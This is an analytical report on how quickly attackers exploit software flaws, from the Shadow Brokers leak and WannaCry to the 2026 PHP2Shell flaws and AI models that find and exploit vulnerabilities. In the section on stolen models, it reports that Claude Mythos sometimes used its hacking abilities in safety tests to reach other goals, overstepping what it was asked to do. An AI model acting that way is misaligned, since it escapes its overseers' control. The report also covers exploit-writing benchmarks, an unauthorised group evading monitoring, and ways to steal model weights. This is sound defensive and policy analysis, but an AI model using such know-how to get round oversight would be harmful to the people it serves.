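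Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but they didn't describe any particular attack. That may be partly because the buyers wanted secrecy. An exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw, so a broker who has paid for one has a strong incentive not to publish it. The Shadow Brokers destroyed the market value of their exploits by giving them away. A private sale can delay the harm, but it also delays the patch, because the software's maker doesn't learn what the thief took.

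### Coruna passes from spies to criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three groups of users in a single year. The exploits form five chains and work on iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. The first exploit in a chain runs the attacker's code in the web browser, and later ones break through further layers of protection until the attacker controls the phone. The victim only has to open a web page. The kit checks the phone's model and software version and picks the exploits that fit.

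In February 2025, Google captured parts of Coruna that a surveillance company's customer was using in an operation. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group in China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location. This version searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for phrases such as "bank account" in the owner's notes.

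Apple patched the newest of Coruna's entry flaws on 22 January 2024, about a year before Google first saw the kit and almost two years before it found the Chinese websites. The exploits no longer worked on up-to-date phones by the time criminals got them, but they were still useful because many people had old software. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

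It is unclear whether Williams's thefts supplied Coruna. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, thought the code very likely came from US government tools. Smalley says Coruna has been directly tied to Williams but doesn't give the evidence.

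Williams is a plausible source of Coruna, but the public evidence falls well short of proof. He was selling throughout the period when the kit's newest exploits would have been most valuable. But the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Coruna, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. Williams sold at least eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, so he supplied only part of it unless some components held several exploits. The kit could also have leaked through a customer, or through somebody who captured it in use, as Symantec suspects happened with Buckeye.

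### DarkSword and the return of free publication

The spread of a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, more closely resembled the Shadow Brokers leak. Researchers found it on the same servers as Coruna and announced it in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026). Within days somebody posted a version on GitHub, where anyone could download it. Cole told CyberScoop that he assumed people were using it all around the world.

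About a quarter of active iPhones and iPads, or hundreds of millions of devices, were on vulnerable versions at the time, according to Apple figures cited by Android Authority. Many of their owners could have upgraded to a newer version of iOS but had chosen not to, and Apple doesn't usually write fixes for them. After the leak it did, according to Codekeeper's *Apple Breaks Precedent, Patches DarkSword for iOS 18 Users*, much as Microsoft had patched Windows XP in 2017.

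Criminals then built large delivery systems around the two kits. *MoldyRoost*, by Roshan and Stein (2026), links more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Sabin (2026) reports in *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* that attackers in another campaign bought about 630 expired domains that nearly 8,000 legitimate websites were still loading code from.

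Unlike a worm, DarkSword doesn't spread from one infected phone to others, so the attackers have to lure each victim separately. If 100,000 iPhones load a malicious page and a quarter are vulnerable, at most 25,000 become infected. If updates cut the vulnerable share to 5 percent, the maximum falls to 5,000. Patching therefore reduces the harm in proportion. The same 80 percent cut in vulnerable devices would also slow a worm's spread.

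Patched neighbours give people who don't update some indirect protection against a worm, but not against an exploit delivered through advertising. Parker (2026) points out in *Half-Click Attacks* that advertising platforms let attackers target phones by software version, so they can show the exploit only to phones on which it will work. If nine people in an office update, the tenth is therefore as exposed as before.

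The criminals are also trying to keep up with the patches. Roshan and Stein found code that chose among four kits according to the phone's version of iOS. One kit was meant for phones already patched against DarkSword, but the copy they found was missing some files, so it doesn't show that the kit works.

iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by ordinary consumers and 0.7 per 1,000 at companies, according to Smalley. Criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75 percent of the detections. The company attributes the lower rate at businesses partly to enforced updates, which would fit the evidence from Windows. But iVerify sells phone security, consumers choose whether to run its scan, and businesses have other protections too.

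On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that over the following weeks it would require every user with a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even those with no signs of an attack, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). WhatsApp did not name the exploits, and The Hacker News inferred the link to Coruna and DarkSword. Nobody had this defence in 2017, when NHS Digital could only advise hospitals to install a patch. WhatsApp can refuse service to people who don't update, and for many of them that will be a stronger reason than a warning.

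### The cases side by side

| Case | From patch to attack | Reach | Difference that may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2008 | About 4 weeks | Millions of computers | Several ways to spread and no kill switch |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | A few hundred thousand disrupted, by the lower estimate | Finished exploit, but a kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 days | Probably tens of thousands of computers | Stolen passwords, but no random scanning of the internet |
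| BlueKeep, 2019 | More than 5 months | No large worm | Unreliable exploit, and a feature that is often off |
| Vault 7, 2017 | No comparable attack | No known mass attack | Mostly documents, and tools for single targets |
| Williams's sales, 2022–2025 | Unknown | At least one unauthorised user besides the broker | Buyers with a reason to keep the exploits secret |
| Coruna, 2025 | About a year to Google's first sighting | More than 42,000 devices robbed | Victims must load a web page |
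| DarkSword, 2026 | Fixes in newer iOS before the public leak | Targets in dozens of countries, total unknown | Free publication, but no spread from phone to phone |

In the first four rows, the longer the patch had been out, the fewer computers the attack reached, but this pattern is not a reliable rule. The kill switch cut WannaCry short, NotPetya's attackers aimed mainly at Ukraine, and BlueKeep lacked a good exploit. Any of these could have produced the same order even if every owner had patched at the same speed. Conficker also kept growing long after its first four weeks.

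To isolate one cause, we would need two cases that differed only in that cause. At least five things vary among these cases: whether a finished exploit was public, whether it could drive a worm, how many machines lacked the patch, whether the attack had a built-in weakness, and what the attackers wanted. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has only eight cases. Some cases also aren't independent. Microsoft and the NSA responded to BlueKeep as they did largely because of WannaCry, and criminals used Coruna and DarkSword together.

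EternalRocks is a fairer comparison with WannaCry. It appeared in the same month and also used EternalBlue, when many machines were still unpatched, but it caused no comparable outbreak. A working exploit and plenty of vulnerable machines were therefore not enough. The attackers' design choices, such as EternalRocks's day-long wait, must have made a large difference.

These comparisons are also skewed toward famous cases. People remember Conficker and WannaCry because they were huge, and BlueKeep because so many experts predicted a disaster. Microsoft has patched other flaws that could have supported a worm, including one in a newer version of SMB in March 2020 and one in its DNS server software that July, and neither led to a global outbreak. Large worms seem to be rare even when a suitable flaw exists. The lack of a large BlueKeep worm is therefore less surprising than it first seems, and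 weaker evidence that the warnings worked.

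## Tests and incidents showing how AI changes the race to patch

In 2017 defenders had 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. In October 2026 somebody tried to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, four days before its developers released a patch. Within a day of the release, one company had counted millions of attack attempts. Few break-ins became public, partly because researchers using AI had found the flaws in August and warned PHP's developers. AI seems to have made finding flaws and writing exploits much faster, but writing and installing fixes still takes weeks or months.

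### How an old PHP bug became an attack

PHP runs on web servers and builds pages when visitors request them. About 69.7 percent of websites whose server language is known use it, according to Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In both, an error interrupts a web request and leaves unfinished or outdated data in memory, which PHP later treats as valid.

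In 2024, the security company Quarkslab audited PHP's core, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed the memory problem behind one of the two flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the problem went unfixed for two years. Nobody had found a practical way to attack the flaw, and every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons. The security team decided by consensus, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

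Mihail Kirov, one of the 2024 auditors, had reported two problems in the same part of the code, one of them only as a crash. He writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that three teams later turned this defect into a working attack within six weeks. Examining the code had become much cheaper since the audit, though the code itself had not changed.

Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August.

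The finders disagree somewhat about how much of this was due to AI. Wiz said a single researcher had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Both accounts can be true, since an expert who knows where to look can leave much of the tedious work to a model. But Calif's account makes the case weaker evidence of what someone without that expertise could do.

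An AI scan also does not guarantee that a serious flaw will be found. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the August reports with showing the full danger of the memory problem.

The case also bears on the argument about keeping flaws secret. RAND had estimated that others find about 5.7 percent of secret flaws each year, but here three teams found the same problem within two weeks. They used some of the same models, and at least one knew about the earlier warning signs, so this was far from a random sample. Still, it fits the concern that the 2017 estimates are now too low because of AI. An agency that found such a flaw today could not safely assume it would have the flaw to itself for five years, as the NSA apparently did with EternalBlue.

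### The leak and the emergency fix

From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman. The patch came out 71 days after Calif's report, whereas AI had helped find the attack in less than a fifth of that time.

During those weeks, the developers arranged for the largest web hosting companies to get the fix before the public. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep everything else secret because the latest AI models can produce exploits for new flaws so quickly.

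The secrecy broke down on 20 October. A pseudonymous user of the Hacker News forum posted some information about the flaws, and by about 15:00 UTC their catalogue numbers were circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier, released copies of PHP that contained the fix, about six hours before the official release. Anyone could compare these with the old version to see what had changed. Chainguard said it had already seen attempted attacks and had made a judgement call.

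Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the patch, including French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna. The precaution caused some of the disruption, as it had at the NHS trusts that disconnected themselves in 2017.

PHP's developers released the patch on 21 October. Sources differ on whether that was the scheduled date. Poireault says it was, but Kirov says the release went out early, and the Foundation says the leak came two days before the target date, which would put the target at 22 October.

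The case shows a weakness in giving some defenders a fix before others. Each company with advance access can protect its customers sooner, but it might also release the fix too early. Microsoft both wrote and distributed the MS17-010 patch, so it had far fewer outsiders to coordinate.

### What attackers did with the flaws

The earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, when an attacker used a commercial anonymity service to target one of Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that the details were stolen or the flaws were discovered independently. Somebody outside the group of defenders therefore probably had at least a partial exploit three days before the first public leak, though Amazon did not know whether the early attempts would have worked on a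 real website.

More attempts reached Amazon's decoys from about 2:00 GMT on 21 October, 12 hours before the official release. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, gave these figures for attempts to exploit the flaws:

| Period on 21 October | Attempts seen by Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| Ten hours before the announcement | Thousands |
| First 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
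| First two hours after it | Hundreds of thousands |
| By the time of Prince's post | Millions |

These figures show how quickly attackers and others began using the leaked details and the patch. Like the counts of blocked WannaCry attacks, they don't show how many servers attackers took over, and some of the attempts may have come from researchers looking for vulnerable servers.

Far fewer break-ins were confirmed. By 29 October, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). The security company Dream described a suspected Chinese campaign that took control of 25 servers, some affiliated with the US government. The attackers used an AI-assisted exploit (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). At a European government body,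 attackers reached password data and two-step login secrets, and there were signs that an AI agent had done some of the work (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

These counts are surely too low, because spies try not to be noticed and a company can take months to discover a break-in. But ransomware on the scale of WannaCry would have been hard to miss, and late October's headlines, such as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, reported nothing like it.

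According to Whittaker, mass hacking did not follow because the details stayed secret long enough for the largest hosts to prepare, and because the flaws were hard to exploit. The attack that did not depend on the website's own code worked on Apache with a built-in PHP module, a common server set-up. On PHP-FPM, another common set-up, the Foundation confirmed a takeover only when the website contained particular code. Far fewer than 70 percent of websites were therefore easy targets. As with BlueKeep, a reliable exploit was hard to make.

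We can't tell how much each reason contributed, because we have no similar incident to compare this one with and nobody knows what attackers would have done if the details had leaked in August. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably right, but the public record would look the same if a spy agency had quietly used one of the flaws for years.

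On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Administrators who had updated promptly in October had to update again four weeks later.

### What a shorter interval does to patching

Comparing the 59-day interval with the minus-four-day one is misleading, because the first runs from the patch to a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of machines, while the second runs to a single attempt on a decoy. Attackers had also tried EternalBlue well before WannaCry.

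It is too early to compare the PHP case with WannaCry itself. By 5 December 2026 the PHP patch had been out for 45 days, while WannaCry struck 59 days after the release of MS17-010. The lack of a PHP worm by that date is only mildly reassuring, because WannaCry had not appeared by day 45 either.

What has clearly changed is how soon attackers start trying in large numbers. Suppose that owners install a patch at a steady pace, so that half of the remaining vulnerable machines get it every h days. The share still vulnerable after t days is

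(1/2)^(t/h).

If h, the time owners take to patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines, is 20 days (an invented figure), about 13 percent of machines are still vulnerable after 59 days. If the attack comes after one day, 97 percent are still vulnerable. To reduce that to 13 percent within a day, owners would have to patch 59 times as fast, fixing half of the remaining machines about every eight hours.

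Few organisations could do that by asking staff to work harder, and it would be hardest for those that delay patches to avoid disrupting patient care, as many in the NHS did in 2017. The US government gave its agencies until 29 October, eight days after the PHP fix was released, to install it. That is fast for a large bureaucracy but far slower than the attackers.

Giving large hosts early access to a fix avoids part of the problem. If companies that run 60 percent of the affected servers install the fix before it is announced, at most 40 percent are vulnerable when the attacks begin, however soon that is. This may be the most useful change since 2017, but it requires many companies to keep a secret for weeks.

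### How well models write exploits

Researchers can also test models by giving them known flaws and checking whether they produce a working exploit without expert help. In the PHP case, experts and models worked together, which makes it hard to tell how much the models contributed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, solved every task in ExploitBench, an academic test of this kind, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a harder test. Of the three tests, the rebuilt version is the most like the race after a patch, because an attacker who studies a new patch is also working with a recent flaw. The model may have scored higher on the original ExploitBench because the older flaws were easier, or because it had learned about some of them in training.

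An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a score of 39 percent can be almost as alarming as 100 percent. If a software company patches ten serious flaws on the same day, and a model has an independent 39 percent chance of exploiting each, it has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.61¹⁰) of exploiting at least one. The true chance would be lower if the test's designers had picked flaws that were unusually suitable for exploits, or if the same obstacles stopped the model on all ten.

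Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested two OpenAI models on the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which use real systems rather than invented puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Both results are success rates, not times, so they can't be compared with the 59 days. The best evidence on time still comes from the PHP flaws. A Wiz researcher took one week to develop an attack, and strangers published new exploits a few hours after the patch. Some of those strangers may have worked from the leaked details instead of the patch, and some presumably used no AI. Skilled people could turn patches into exploits long before 2026, so the speed in October can't all be credited to AI.

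### The UK institute's hardest test network

Writing an exploit is only one step in an attack. WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their damage by moving between machines inside an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can move between machines in this way without human help.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's two earlier ranges, in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of them. The institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

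On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The designers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. A run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

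The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

The lack of defenders is probably the test's most important limitation. A model that tries many approaches may cause failed logins, crashed programs and odd traffic, any of which could alert a security team. The test can't show whether the two models would have gone unnoticed, or how much they would have achieved before somebody shut the network down, as the Southport and Ormskirk trust did during WannaCry.

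The effect of the extra access is harder to judge. Attackers often start with some access, such as a stolen password, so the mistake may have changed the type of attack being tested more than it made the test unrealistic. But the result doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

The institute says that its result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A test on a simulated network is fairly good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence of the first, because it covers one simulated network rather than many real systems.

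Nobody had planted a way in, which matters for the race to patch because installing every available patch does not protect a company from a flaw that the attacker's model has just found. Other defences then matter more, such as separate networks, limited administrator accounts and people who watch for intruders. They already mattered against NotPetya, which used stolen passwords to spread to patched computers.

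### Project Glasswing and the wait for fixes

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Its founding members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results six weeks later. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

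Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its counts on 22 May show how few of the serious flaws had reached the end of the process:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
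| Of those, patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked because the maintainers, who look after a project's code, had asked for them that way. People confirmed that the model had found a real flaw in 90.6 percent of the cases they checked, so false alarms were a minor problem.

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. The figure is low partly because Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently, and software makers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that were made without an announcement. But it says a real shortage of people is also part of the reason. Several maintainers told it they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

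Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If this average covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched by May, it is too low, because it leaves out the difficult ones, which were still open. PHP's memory flaw took ten weeks with several people working on it full time.

Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's software with a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. The severity of these vulnerabilities wasn't specified, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75. Even so, the contrast suggests that open-source fixes are delayed largely because volunteers have limited time and coordinating with them takes work.

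AI also adds to that work. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and went through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes each decision and works on each patch.

Anthropic concludes that verifying, reporting and patching flaws now limits progress more than finding them does. It has an interest in saying its model is extremely good at finding flaws, but the PHP case independently supports the claim. Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

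A count of flaws found and fixed also can't show how much safer the software has become, since nobody knows how many remain. Fixing 271 serious flaws makes a big difference if the program had 300, but if it had 10,000, an attacker with a similar model will probably find others.

### Servers and equipment that miss the fix

The Glasswing counts stop when a patch exists, but EternalBlue did its worst damage after that point. Evidence from 2026 suggests that installing patches has not become much easier, partly because there are more of them. A Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing for some time. A hospital that already hesitates to restart its computers once a month will be more reluctant if it has to do so every week.

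The ordinary patch for PHP2Shell covered only PHP 8.2 and later, although the flaws go back to version 5.4, released in 2012. Many servers run older versions than the patch covers, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), so their owners could not simply install it. PHP's security team also published minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, much as Microsoft had done for Windows XP, but as source code that the owner or a supplier has to build into a working program. Owners of servers running anything older generally have to move to a new version, which can break the website.

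Other copies of PHP are inside products whose owners may not know they have it. The security company Huntress advised organisations to look for copies in hosting control panels, Windows applications and other vendors' software. In the campaign that Dream described, the attackers used PHP2Shell on a large vendor's firewall software and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. An administrator usually can't replace one component of a firewall and has to wait for the vendor to test and release an update. The NHS had the same problem with MRI scanners that still ran Windows XP.

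A faster patch from PHP's developers helps such equipment only once the vendor passes it on, and a vendor that has stopped supporting the product never will. Owners can still put the device on a separate network or block access to it from the internet. That is harder for a firewall, which has to be connected to the internet to work.

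## What the case implies for a stolen AI model

Journalists and researchers use the NSA leak as a warning about AI models. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites the Shadow Brokers as an example of government hacking tools reaching bad actors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists the NSA among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

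The case is good evidence that a determined thief could steal a model, but weaker evidence about what would happen after the theft, because a model's weights differ from EternalBlue in most of the ways that mattered in 2017.

| Property | EternalBlue | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes minutes, and nobody can recall the copies | Takes longer because the files are huge, but nobody can recall the copies |
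| Running it | An ordinary computer | Several specialised chips, owned or rented |
| Effect of one fix | MS17-010 made it useless on a patched machine | Each flaw the model finds needs its own patch, and some uses have none |
| Defenders' access to the same tool | Only after the leak | Possible from the start, since the developer keeps the original |
| Warning | The thieves advertised it three months before releasing it | Probably little, since the thief has no reason to advertise |
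| Loss of value | As owners install the patch | As equally good models become freely available |

### From the theft to the first attack

Model weights are somewhat easier to guard than the NSA's exploits because they are much larger. In 2024, RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes, while the Shadow Brokers' first archive of free tools held less than 300 megabytes. If a company's hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the machines that hold a two-terabyte model, copying the weights over the network would take 23 days, during which somebody might notice. Copying the NSA archive at that speed would take five minutes. The company could still use the model, because one megabyte per second is enough to send more than 150,000 words of answers each second. The limit would not stop someone who can carry out a hard drive, as Peter Williams did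 at Trenchant.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak is known to have led to a large attack, but those models were far less capable than the best models of 2026.

A thief also needs computing power. A two-terabyte model would need at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which would stop many amateurs but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. According to RAND, the only other thing a thief needs is the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost under $5 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The thief could then use the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

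For Nolan, another difference is that a person had to choose to use the NSA's tools, whereas Mythos sometimes used its hacking abilities in Anthropic's safety tests to reach some other goal, in ways that surprised its developers. NotPetya also spread from Ukraine to the rest of the world without anyone directing each step, which weakens this contrast. But NotPetya could use only the routes its developers had built in, which analysts could find by reading the code, while a model can try something new when one route fails. A model would also be unlikely to stop the way WannaCry did, after someone registered a web address.

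Defenders have one big advantage they lacked in 2017, because a model's developer can let them use the original, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model found these flaws in a red-team exercise, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. The government could therefore start fixing them before an enemy with a similar model found them.

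Defenders would probably get less warning of a stolen model than they did of the stolen NSA tools. The Shadow Brokers advertised their Windows tools, and the NSA could tell Microsoft exactly which flaw to fix. Someone who stole a model to use it would keep quiet. Even if the company noticed the theft, it could only warn that somebody had a powerful tool for finding flaws, and run its own copy to guess which flaws the thief would find.

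A stolen model loses its value to the thief when everyone else can get an equally good one. If freely available models catch up nine months after a company finishes its model, a thief who steals it three months after it is finished has a six-month lead. The danger to the public continues after that lead ends, because many more people then have the same ability. In Nolan's article, the security executive Emanuel Salmona says that people at Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 18 months.

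### One flaw or many

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue with a single bulletin, but whoever holds a stolen model can use it to look for new flaws after each fix.

Suppose defenders have already found and fixed a share q of the flaws that a thief's model would find in some product. If the model finds k flaws and we treat them as independent, the chance that at least one of them still works is 1 − qᵏ. These figures are invented:

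- With one flaw and 90 percent fixed, the chance is 10 percent.
- With ten flaws and 90 percent fixed, it is 65 percent.
- With ten flaws and 99 percent fixed, it is again about 10 percent.

Defenders would therefore have to cut the share they miss by 90% to be as safe against ten flaws as against one. In practice the flaws would not be independent. A defender who runs the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws as the thief, which helps whoever starts first. The developer can always start first, although writing and installing patches still takes time.

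Separate networks, limited administrator accounts and offline backups help even when defenders don't know which flaw an attacker is using. That makes them a better guide to defending against a stolen model than MS17-010, Microsoft's patch for specific Windows flaws.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview without permission. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they communicated in a private Discord channel and reached the model through a contractor's computing environment by guessing its web address.

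Bloomberg first reported that a group of users had gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the other accounts largely repeat its story. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group guessed the model's address from Anthropic's past practices. It知 knew about those practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (Tom's Hardware) says the hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software tool that someone else had already compromised. Anthropic could therefore have had this problem even if its own servers were secure.

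The group reportedly asked Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. It still had access about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised use, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its monitoring had missed the group. The NSA had likewise relied on sensors that raised no alarm while Buckeye was using some of the agency's tools.

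Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Little more seems to have become public since then, and the missing details include the result of the investigation and when the access ended. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later essay on security at AI companies, still refers to the "reported breach".

None of these accounts suggests that anyone copied the Mythos weights, although Fortune's headline said the group had "leaked" the model. When somebody uses a model over the internet, servers that the company controls or rents run it and send back only the answer. The company can block further requests by cancelling an account, changing the address or cutting off a contractor. None of these measures stops a thief who has the weights, because the thief can run the model on other machines without sending the company a request.

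Even after losing access to a model, a user still knows about any flaws they found. A user who has collected enough of the model's answers can also train another model on them, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. The American companies can close the accounts involved, but they can't recall a model already trained on the answers.

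David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China must already have done so. A spy agency could recruit a contractor, but this case is no evidence that one did. Lindner argued more convincingly that a leak was bound to happen, because about 40 companies had access to Mythos and thousands of people could probably use it. Giving a model to more defenders therefore makes it harder to contain.

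### Guarding the weights

Much of the debate about protecting models uses the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each is defined by the attackers a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
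| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights or get closer to them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one method don't make up for weak defences against another, because a thief can choose the weakly defended one. The report said that reaching security level 5, meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

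Lisa Thiergart, who now leads work on a level 5 standard, estimated in the 2025 talk *Security* that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3, which would not protect them against a state. Both estimates are informed guesses because the companies don't publish their levels.

The best argument for putting security first is that a theft can't be undone, as with the NSA's tools. A company can add a missing safeguard to its own service later, but not to a stolen copy. The argument is stronger if models can do AI research, because a thief could then use a stolen model to build better ones and might keep the lead long after others had matched the original.

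*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for security level 5, meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved code could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave, so the weights should remain inside even if the other defences failed. Critical operations would need approval from two people.

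The two-person rule could stop an insider like Williams. Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's hacking unit, is among the people thanked in the draft for their contributions.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures needed for level 5. The plan is to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029, which is too late for the models of 2026.

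Sceptics can reply that the NSA had vetted staff, guarded buildings and decades of experience, and still lost its tools. An AI company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough. The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed widely about what the extra expense would achieve. Some said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought level 3 might already be enough.

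Even if a developer secures the weights, others could still copy the model's abilities through distillation or by learning how the developer trained it. A later RAND report says that insights about training are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation.

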